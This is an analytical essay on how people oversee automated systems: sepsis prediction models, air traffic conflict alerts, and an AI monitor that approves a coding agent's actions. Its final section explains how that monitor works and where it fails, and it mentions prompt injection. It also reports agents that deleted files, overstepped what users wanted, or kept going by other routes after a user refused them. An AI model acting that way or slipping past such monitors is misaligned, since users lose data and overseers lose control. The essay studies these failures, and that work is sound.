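Hospitals adopted the sepsis model before outsiders had tested it properly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and about seven out of eight alerts were false. Clinicians had promptly treated most of the sepsis cases it caught, and only 183 of them, or 7% of all sepsis cases, were patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

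The usual measure of such models is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. The Epic model had an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, and that its analysis was not wrong. He considers those codes imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

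### How suspicion can pass for prediction

A model with a poor AUROC of 0.63 that detects only a third of cases might still be useful if it detects them early. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this on 77,582 stays at the same hospital in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They calculated the model's accuracy using three data cutoffs, each earlier than the last.

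| Scores that counted | AUROC | Miss rate | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 21% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 62% | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians first acted as if they suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 80% | 5% |

The clinicians' actions were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria) or a lactate test (a sign that organs are short of oxygen). In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the formal definition. A model can therefore seem to predict an illness that somebody has already noticed:

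1. A nurse or doctor sees that something is wrong with a patient, perhaps from cues that nobody records.
2. The doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics.
3. The orders go into the electronic record, which supplies the model's data.
4. In the past cases used to build the model, patients with such orders often turned out to have sepsis. The formula therefore gives the orders weight, and the patient's score goes up.
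5. Some time later, the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. Anyone who looks back at the records will see a high score before the onset and count it as a successful prediction.

Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the data. The model's accuracy fell most when they excluded everything after the order for a blood culture, a test doctors may request when they strongly suspect sepsis, but hardly fell when they excluded everything after the order for fluids. The Epic model also used antibiotics as an input.

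Leakage probably does not explain the whole drop, since predicting an illness earlier is harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model using data such as vital signs and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the decline may therefore come from having less information.

The scoring method may also have understated both models' performance. Each patient's result was the highest score before the cut-off. For patients with sepsis, the cut-off often came within hours of admission, whereas a patient who stayed well and had none of the orders could keep receiving scores for days, with more chances of a high one. The 0.47 may therefore be slightly too low, but the correction would have to be large for the model to be useful when clinicians most needed it.

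### Newer models do better

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible kind of model that each hospital can adjust to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians' first orders. In the cases it caught, the model was typically one to seven hours ahead of the clinicians. This is strong evidence that a sepsis model does not have to rely on orders for tests and antibiotics.

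*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, by Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), mostly agrees. They ran the second version silently at a Boston-area health system, so its scores could not influence the staff. Ignoring everything after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics made little or no difference. Ignoring everything after the first lactate test reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 under the definition of sepsis on which the model was trained. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly, which is hard to square with that figure. (A second measure of accuracy, which gives more weight to false alerts, improved after the same cut, so the result is difficult to interpret.)

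False alerts remain a problem. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, Wong, Currey and colleagues found that only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The false alert rate also depends heavily on how researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. Taking each patient's highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Repeatedly predicting whether sepsis would begin in the next eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

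Hospitals can mute repeated alerts, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later correct one. Tuttle and colleagues tested the standard version without adjusting it to local patients, which probably made the results worse. Wong, Currey and colleagues, using adjusted versions and a 12-hour window, found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 even when they counted every score.

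Better predictions do not necessarily save lives, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Halamka and Cerrato (2022), in *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, thought two then-recent studies strongly suggested that sepsis algorithms might be ready for "prime time". Dutta and colleagues found only one study of the Epic model that showed a possible benefit to patients. In that study, the odds that a patient with sepsis would die in the hospital fell by 44% after the hospital introduced alerts.

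The study may overstate this effect because it compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. When a hospital starts paying more attention to sepsis, it also diagnoses milder cases, so the death rate among diagnosed patients can fall even if the alerts prevent no deaths. Some of the benefit could still be real, since an alert that only flags what a doctor already suspects might speed up treatment or bring in a colleague.

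Work on children is at an earlier stage. Northwestern University's *AI models predict sepsis in children, enable preemptive care* (2025) describes models, developed with data from several hospitals, that predict which children in emergency departments will later develop sepsis. The university says that earlier models had not improved early diagnosis in children. The researchers report a good balance between catching cases and avoiding false alarms, but accurate predictions do not yet show that care improves.

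Many hospitals have not moved to the second, better version of the Epic model. According to the company, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### When the answers come from people too

Even the second version's good results also depend on clinicians. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient's organs were failing and clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. They acknowledge that this leaves out anyone with sepsis who never received treatment. If the model had flagged such a patient, the study would have counted a false alarm. The results therefore show that the model can flag sepsis before clinicians suspect it, but they cannot show that it finds patients whom clinicians would never have suspected.

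Clinicians would also like to act before the official time of onset. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians who read about eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the definition commonly used to train such models. People answering a survey about sepsis are probably more alert to it than people on a busy ward, so the real gap may be smaller. But a warning three hours before the official onset could still come too late to help a good clinician.

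Some inputs also depend on people. Epic advises against relying on the second version's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the study. A blood count is routine, but someone has to order it. The model's data also include nurses' assessments. Dutta and colleagues describe newer systems that use large language models to search doctors' and nurses' notes for information such as a suspicion of infection. This may well improve predictions, but it makes the clinician's suspicion an explicit input.

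An automated checker can therefore depend on the human judgment it is supposed to replace, and a good test score may hide this because it comes from a period when people were still doing the job. Suppose a hospital trusts its sepsis alerts so much that nurses check patients less often and doctors wait for an alert before ordering tests. The model then has less information, and its accuracy drops just as the staff begin to rely on it. If people also stop noticing cases that the model misses, those cases never enter the records, and its measured miss rate could even improve. All of this could happen even if the staff lost none of their skill.

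A good way to look for leakage is Kamran and colleagues' method of cutting off the data before the first human action and measuring how much accuracy is left. A comparison model that never uses human actions helps separate leakage from the ordinary difficulty of predicting earlier. Neither technique corrects faulty sepsis labels. To do that, doctors would have to review a sample of patient records, including those of patients nobody treated for sepsis.

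A warning system can benefit from depending on human judgment. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) starts from the observation that nurses often recognise a worsening patient by intuition, before routine measurements reveal it. A system called CONCERN is designed to use this intuition. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains that nurses note their worries throughout the electronic record, for instance in comments beside a measurement, but colleagues rarely look at them. CONCERN searches for these signals and turns them into a warning for the whole care team. A hospital that uses it knows that the warnings come from nurses' observations and that it still needs nurses at the bedside.

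## How air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart

Air traffic control has a clearer standard for testing software than sepsis care, where doctors disagree about when the condition begins. In most US airspace between airports, two aircraft on radar must stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. En route controllers enforce this limit. Each watches a block of airspace called a sector, talks to its pilots by radio and passes each aircraft to the next sector (a handoff). Computers have done part of this work for decades, so there is some evidence of how well the arrangement has worked.

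### Experts see events

In the early 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned a cognitive task analysis as the basis for a new training course for en route controllers. Researchers gave novices, intermediates and experts problems to solve on paper and in a radar simulator, and compared their approaches. A simulator can present everyone with the same traffic, whereas fire commanders each describe a different fire. The analysis produced a list of 13 primary tasks, a mental model of how experts organise their knowledge, three categories of strategy and a hierarchy of goals.

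The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a review of human factors in air traffic control, draws on this work to suggest that experienced controllers may directly see an event involving several aircraft where others see individual aircraft. One such event is a conflict, in which two aircraft are on course to come too close. This matters because the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of aircraft, so a controller could not keep up by checking each pair in turn. Twelve aircraft make 66 pairs, and 20 make 190.

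Experience also changes which events need thought. A controller who has seen a situation before may remember the right action, as the fire commanders did, while a newcomer facing the same event may have to invent a solution under time pressure. Even a veteran from another centre can be a newcomer in this sense, because much of the skill is knowing one area's routes, terrain and procedures. A few interviews at one centre are therefore a poor basis for automating the job everywhere.

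Controllers also have strategies for managing their own attention. They decide which tasks can wait, rehearse details they will need later and, if there is time, check that a plan has covered every aircraft. In heavy traffic they change their criteria for granting pilots' requests and pass work to less busy colleagues. A controller might therefore refuse a request that they would have granted when traffic was lighter, even if nothing about the pilot's aircraft had changed. Anyone who trained a program on past decisions would need to know how busy the controller was each time.

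### What goes into "the picture"

Controllers call their mental image of the traffic "the picture". Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, tried to list everything that belongs in it. They interviewed eight controllers who were working as instructors at the FAA's academy. Before the interviews, they replayed one or two real incidents from recorded data to jog the instructors' memories. They then asked about the goals of each task, the decisions it required and the information behind each decision. They sorted the answers into three levels:

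- Perception covers facts such as an aircraft's identity, position, altitude and speed, and whether the pilot read an instruction back correctly.
- Comprehension means working out what the facts add up to, such as how far an aircraft has strayed from its assigned route or how a storm will affect the sector's workload.
- Projection is about the near future: where each aircraft is going, how close two of them will come, and what turning one of them would do to the rest of the traffic.

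Endsley and Rodgers suggest that a novice might perceive as much as an expert but be worse at combining it, though they did not test this on novices. An earlier study of operational errors, cases where controllers had let aircraft get too close, offers some support. It attributed 57% of the errors to problems involving the radar display. Controllers had misidentified information in 14% of all errors and used displayed information inappropriately in 47%, with some errors in both groups. Showing controllers more information would not obviously help with the second, more common problem.

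A controller can also lose part of the picture after building it. Endsley and Rodgers recount a near-collision between two airliners, a DC-10 and an L-1011. The controller had seen that they might conflict, but became absorbed in less important tasks. He didn't keep watching the two aircraft or mention them to the colleague who relieved him. One of the pilots swerved at the last minute, and 24 people were injured.

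The list of requirements has limits. The eight instructors had been away from live traffic for 11 months on average, and the researchers asked what controllers would ideally like to know, including things that no equipment of the time could supply. The researchers did not rank the items because, they explain, weather may be secondary on a clear day, but a controller still has to know enough about it to notice when that changes.

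### From 13 tasks to 633

The most recent large analysis, *Cognitive Task Analyses of Air Traffic Management (ATM) Workforce* (Hall, Grigg and colleagues, 2025), comes from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. It describes 633 tasks, of which 368 belong to radar controllers and the associates who sit beside them. The rest belong to supervisors, traffic managers and controllers of ocean airspace. The 368 tasks are about 28 times the 13 of the 1990s because MITRE divided the job more finely.

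The team first drafted its descriptions with in-house experts. It then spent about 60 hours watching people work at centres in Seattle, Oakland and Miami, and asked staff about what it could not see. One of the two layers in each description is a flow diagram, which shows the order of the tasks and the points where a controller has to choose. In a handoff, for example, the request arrives by computer or by voice, and the controller evaluates it and then accepts it, rejects it or discusses it with the other sector.

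The thinking happens in "Evaluate", so every box in the diagram links to a second, more detailed model. These models use GOMS (goals, operators, methods and selection rules), a notation that breaks expert work into steps lasting from a twentieth of a second to a few seconds. The model for evaluating a handoff includes the controller's workload, the weather, any traffic restrictions and whether the flight plan is valid, along with the screens where she looks these up.

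The visits improved the drafts. In one sector, mountains blocked some radio signals, so the controller had to choose a transmitter based on the aircraft's position. The choice takes moments, but a wrong one could stop the pilot from hearing an instruction. The team added this step after seeing a controller do it. Hall and colleagues think the conversations with staff were perhaps more important than the observation, since much of the job is invisible.

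Hall and colleagues did not measure how well anyone performed, and they deliberately concentrated on frequent tasks. The critical decision method instead looks for rare, difficult incidents. To study uncommon events, which 60 hours of observation will mostly miss, they recommend simulations. They also acknowledge that their models often include more thinking than a controller actually does, because they wanted to make the decisions clear rather than predict how long each task takes.

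### One conflict, four functions

Once designers have a list of tasks, they must still decide which ones a computer should do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the most influential scheme for deciding. It divides any job, including overseeing an AI system, into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. In choosing an action, for example, a computer might list the options, recommend one, carry it out once a person approves, or carry it out unless a person objects in time.

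Suppose two airliners are flying at 35,000 feet and 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. One is heading east and is 80 miles from the point where their paths cross. The other is heading north and is 84 miles from it. After *t* minutes, the distance between them in miles is:

distance = √((80 − 8*t*)² + (84 − 8*t*)²)

The two aircraft are closest after 10.25 minutes, when each is two miles from the crossing point and they are 2.8 miles apart, which is too close. If the northbound aircraft slows by 30 knots straight away, they come no closer than 6.6 miles, which is legal. (The figures are invented and ignore wind and the time it takes to slow down.) In a US en route centre, people and computers would divide the work roughly as follows.

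| Function | In this conflict | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Find both aircraft's positions, altitudes, speeds and routes | Mostly computers, but the controller hears pilots' requests and reports by radio |
| Analysing it | Work out that they will pass 2.8 miles apart | Both: software looks for conflicts, and the controller projects the paths herself, often with lines drawn on the screen |
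| Choosing an action | Decide to slow the northbound aircraft by 30 knots | The controller, who can have software test the idea first |
| Carrying it out | Give the instruction, check that the pilot repeats it correctly and see that the aircraft slows | The controller and the pilot |

The software test in the third row is called trial planning. The controller enters a change she is considering, and the computer checks whether it would create a conflict with other traffic. She still has to think of the change, and Hall and colleagues describe the check as optional.

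Timing affects how useful each kind of help is. If the controller waits five minutes before slowing the aircraft, the two come within 4.7 miles of each other, and she needs a stronger measure such as a turn or a change of altitude. One alert system used in five European countries gives 90 seconds' warning. In this example, it would go off when the aircraft were about 13 and 17 miles from the crossing point, much too late for a small change of speed. Such an alert is a last resort, and a controller who relied on it would have only abrupt solutions left.

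Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them, so designers should first ask how a given degree of automation would affect a person's workload, awareness and skill. They should then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm its mistakes would do. A mistaken conflict warning only makes the controller glance at the screen, but a mistaken turn could put an aircraft in the path of a third one. This is a good reason to automate analysis more than decisions, at least until the automated decisions have a long record of being right.

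### Alerts that controllers have already dealt with

The FAA's conflict alert comes on when a computer projects that two aircraft are about to get too close. After several incidents in which controllers did not seem to have responded properly, senior FAA managers asked for a study. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared 607 conflict alerts with voice recordings to see what controllers had done and when.

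Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in en route centres and 44% in terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. None of the ignored alerts involved an operational error. When controllers did respond to a situation, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. About a third of the alerts were so short that either the controller must already have solved the problem or it had gone away by itself.

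Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81% to 87% of the alerts were nuisance alerts, which the software issued as designed but which gave controllers no useful information. The higher figure seems to come from adding the 62% of en route alerts that got no response to the two-thirds of the remaining 38% in which the controller had acted before the alert. The same calculation for terminal facilities gives the lower figure.

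Other counts are lower. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), the same researchers used only the alerts without a response, which puts the en route figure at 62%. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks to judge whether each of 497 alerts was true or false, and found that 47% were false. These figures are compatible, because an alert can be true and still be useless to a controller who has already turned one of the aircraft. (None of them is a false alarm rate. That would require counting all the harmless pairs of aircraft that set off no alert.)

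"Nuisance" may be too harsh for some of these alerts. Voice recordings cannot show whether a controller looked at the two aircraft, saw that they would pass safely and rightly said nothing. An alert that comes after the controller has acted would also have been useful if she had missed the conflict. Most of the system's benefit comes from the remaining 13% to 19% of alerts, and the study does not establish how many of those conflicts controllers would have noticed in time without help.

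Many false alerts come from missing information. If one pilot has already agreed to level off below the other aircraft, a program that only extends the current paths will still predict a conflict. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest future work on including pilots' intentions in the calculation. Until then, they recommend alerts that become more noticeable as a situation gets more urgent, and a "snooze" function that brings a silenced alert back if the situation changes. A snooze function might also help hospitals that mute repeated sepsis alerts.

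### Do false alerts make controllers careless?

Allendoerfer and colleagues worry that so many useless alerts will teach controllers to ignore the real ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing five facilities. Where more alerts were false, controllers were no more likely to miss true ones, no slower to respond to them and no more likely to let aircraft get too close. This is better evidence than the worry alone, although a comparison of only five facilities could have missed a modest effect.

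*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examines a control system in West African upper airspace that recorded 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months, about one a day. The study argues that false alerts distract controllers and can weaken their grasp of the traffic. It also warns that controllers might start to disregard alarms if frequent false ones sound the same as the rest. This is plausible, and giving each type of alarm a distinctive sound would be a simple precaution.

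The American result probably depends on how controllers work. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often responded to a conflict before the alert, so they were evidently watching the traffic themselves rather than waiting for alerts. False alerts do little harm when controllers work this way. If they came to rely on the software to find conflicts, ignoring an alert would become much more dangerous, and a study of how they work now could not show how they would behave then.

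### When the computer suggests an answer

There is less evidence about how controllers treat advice on what to do. The best example in the MITRE study comes from Oakland, whose controllers manage traffic over the Pacific. They work largely without radar, and messages to pilots can take time to arrive. Their system, ATOP, is more automated than the one for domestic traffic. It lists flights that need attention, warns of conflicts and suggests altitudes. After the controller edits a flight plan, it can also send the revised route to the pilot, which automates part of carrying out the decision.

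Hall and colleagues saw controllers search for other altitudes when they did not like the ones ATOP suggested, but did not report how often this happened or whether the controllers' choices were better. The controllers may have known something the system did not take into account, or they may have preferred their habits. To find out, researchers could record each rejected suggestion, ask the controller soon afterwards why they rejected it, and calculate what would have happened if they had accepted it.

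Sometimes the reason for distrusting a tool is clear. Supervisors decide when a sector is getting too busy for one team and should be split in two. They have a display that predicts how full each sector will be, but it leaves out aircraft flying under visual flight rules, whose pilots are mainly responsible for seeing and avoiding others. Supervisors know this, so they also look at the radar screens and listen to how hectic the radio sounds. They notice a controller's posture and tone of voice too, which may show how well that person is coping with the workload, something a count of aircraft doesn't measure.

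### Why this job is easier to automate than firefighting

Air traffic control produces the data that an automated system needs. Allendoerfer and colleagues used radar and voice recordings to reconstruct hundreds of situations second by second, whereas researchers studying fire commanders had to rely on the commanders' memories of what a fire looked like. The minimum separation between aircraft is a set number, so a program can calculate whether two aircraft broke it, but fire commanders have no such number for judging whether a floor is about to collapse. Feedback is also quick, because two aircraft on crossing paths pass each other within minutes.

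When a controller turns an aircraft early and no conflict happens, nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether the turn was necessary. But airliners mostly fly planned routes at steady speeds, so an analyst can extend the original paths and estimate how close the aircraft would have come. Sepsis researchers face the same difficulty when a doctor treats a patient before the illness is certain, but they can't estimate nearly as well how the infection would have developed without antibiotics.

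These advantages apply best to the narrow question of whether two aircraft will get too close. A controller also has to keep traffic moving, avoid overloading the next sector and decide whose request can wait, and no single number measures success at those tasks. In 1997, the National Research Council thought people were far better than the AI of the time at noticing subtle cues and adapting to unusual events. That judgment is too old to apply to current AI systems, but unusual events remain difficult for any system that depends on past data or established procedures.

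Space launches are a recent example. They close off areas of sky where debris could fall, and they were so new to en route centres that no published task list covered them. When MITRE's team watched a launch from the Miami centre, a traffic coordinator read the coordinates of the danger area aloud from a printout and typed them into the computer. The coordinator also followed the launch live on YouTube and told the supervisors how it was going.

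## Approving the actions of a coding agent

An AI coding agent chooses actions and a person checks them, whereas in air traffic control a person chooses the action and software can check it. The agent writes and changes programs by running commands on the user's computer, and a bad command can delete files or send private data to the wrong place. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask the user to approve every command and file change before it went ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as a safe default, but it meant users could not start a large task and walk away.

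Anthropic has since handed most of these approvals to an AI monitor, in a feature called auto mode. It introduced auto mode in March 2026, made it the default for most plans in August, and now starts interactive sessions in it on every plan. In Anthropic's own test, the monitor stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. How much that result means depends on what people were doing when they approved commands.

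### Prompts and plans

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone can't show that, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users' settings are better evidence. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

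Users reject 39% of plans. A plan describes what Claude Code intends to do, and the user can accept it or send it back before any work starts. The 39% suggests that people read plans, probably partly because only the user really knows whether a plan is what they wanted. It is not a count of dangers caught, since a user may reject a plan only because they'd like the work done differently.

Plans are also easier to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and displays of changed text give approvers the most information, while most prompts show a raw command on a single line, which gives the least. A short command that runs a script looks the same whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them.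 In 80, the user had let all actions through without prompts, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do. (A few reports evidently involved both.)

Experienced users are less likely to approve each of a coding agent's actions individually, but they interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of work steps. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

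These users seem to have shifted their attention from single commands to the direction of the work, much as air traffic controllers watch the traffic and often act before an alert. Some of the change may have other causes. People who dislike hands-off work may stop using the tool before their 750th session, and someone who doesn't approve each step has more opportunities to interrupt.

### What approvers look at

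*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a cognitive task analysis of this job. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests and then surveyed 115. The cues people described were the type of action, how far it reaches, whether they could undo it, whether they expected it and whether it fits the task. In the survey, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at anything unexpected. In addition, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it full administrator rights.

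Whether a command fits the task is the hardest of these cues to automate, because the command alone doesn't show it. Deleting a folder may be right or disastrous, depending on what the user asked for and whose folder it is. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the same point about agents in general and contrasts them with older permission screens, which people also tended to ignore.

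People don't apply these cues to every prompt. Just under half of Salerno's respondents said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim, and a fifth approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the agent kept asking for similar permissions, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said they read nothing when a delivery was due in three hours. Since few people like to admit carelessness, it is probably more common than these figures suggest.

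After enough prompts, people stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that asking more often can make oversight less safe. As an example, it compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who has already approved 300 routine actions when a malicious one arrives. Fatigue also makes the record of past approvals unreliable. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. A monitor trained on users' clicks could easily learn to approve by default.

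Approvers also have few chances to improve. Dangerous commands are rare, and although developers soon notice a deleted database, they may never find out about leaked data. The interviews mostly covered general habits. A critical decision method interview about one command that somebody nearly approved might bring out more of the cues approvers use.

### How the monitor works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, divides the agent's actions into three tiers:

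1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead at once. So do commands that the user has specifically allowed, although auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let almost any command through.
2. Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them later.
3. The monitor checks everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

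The monitor is a language model that works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block the action if in doubt. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If the filter blocks it, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so only a minority need the slower and more expensive reasoning.

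The monitor receives what the user has written and the actions the agent is attempting, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to influence the monitor toward a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It removes the results because they can contain text from web pages and files, where an outsider might have planted instructions. Without this information, the monitor can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

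Anthropic also tested the monitor with other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and results made it do worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped, perhaps because a long record is harder to follow. With only the agent's actions as input, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The monitor therefore relies mainly on the user's messages to approve actions.

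If the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer route. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, and the user gets prompts again. The user can also look through the blocked actions and approve one.

Overseers don't always want an agent to try another route after a refusal. One of Salerno's interviewees, who was approving actions by hand, refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on in some other way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had set. Auto mode instructs the agent not to work around a block, and the monitor also checks its next attempt.

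### One dangerous command each

For its August 2026 comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

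Anthropic also reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked six that the monitor allowed. Subtraction gives the other two combinations:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A common reason for keeping a person involved is that a second pair of eyes will catch what the first one misses. If people and the monitor had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the monitor's 116 misses, or about 16. They caught six. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large shortfall, so the commands that got past the monitor were probably harder for people to recognise as well. (Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one or two awkward ones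 could explain the shortfall.)

Requiring both the person and the monitor to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the monitor alone. Stopping those six extra commands would have required every tester to keep answering prompts.

Early in a session, the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked only about 5%, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but the later figure may also include a larger share of careless testers, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue can't explain all the misses, because even early in a session the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

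### Would careful reviewers do better?

Anthropic tested its own product, chose the commands, and benefits when its agents can work longer without interruption. It has also argued against rules that would require people to approve every agent action. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the monitor. He also wants more independent confirmation that auto mode resists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads.

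Anthropic commissioned an outside company to test for prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with every check switched off. The models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks, so the test provides little evidence of how well the monitor works.

The testers also had no stake in the code. A developer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully, and would know which files matter. Anthropic's evidence from real sessions partly addresses this objection. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were doing their own work, but they also chose their own mode,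 and may have done so according to the task. An AI model graded the harm. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison could mislead if the safety systems flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons.

A low score for people who click through prompts doesn't measure how well careful readers can do. In March, Anthropic itself wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully.

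People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 60% of those seven. Their job was easier than in Anthropic's study because the prompts were few and in plain language, and overstepping was common enough to keep people alert. The actions that overstepped were also much milder. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overstepping although many travellers would appreciate it.

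Another group in Yan's experiment saw prompts for only ten actions that a model had selected, including all seven oversteps. They approved 46% of the oversteps, compared with 40% in the group that saw prompts for all 18 actions. Fewer prompts did not make people stricter, although even 18 prompts are unlikely to tire anyone.

A careful developer would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but none of these studies measured how many more. For the minority of developers who read every prompt, the relevant comparison is a careful developer's catch rate.

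### Judging consent

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The false alarm rate was 0.4% and the miss rate was 17%, or about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the test could not include oversteps that everyone overlooked.

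The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of dangerous actions, but it also flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones, so it would have needlessly blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions. The reasoning stage cut these needless blocks to about 40, but it also let through roughly five of the 52 dangerous actions that the filter had correctly flagged.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Or it might treat the user's earlier approval of a similar action as general permission.

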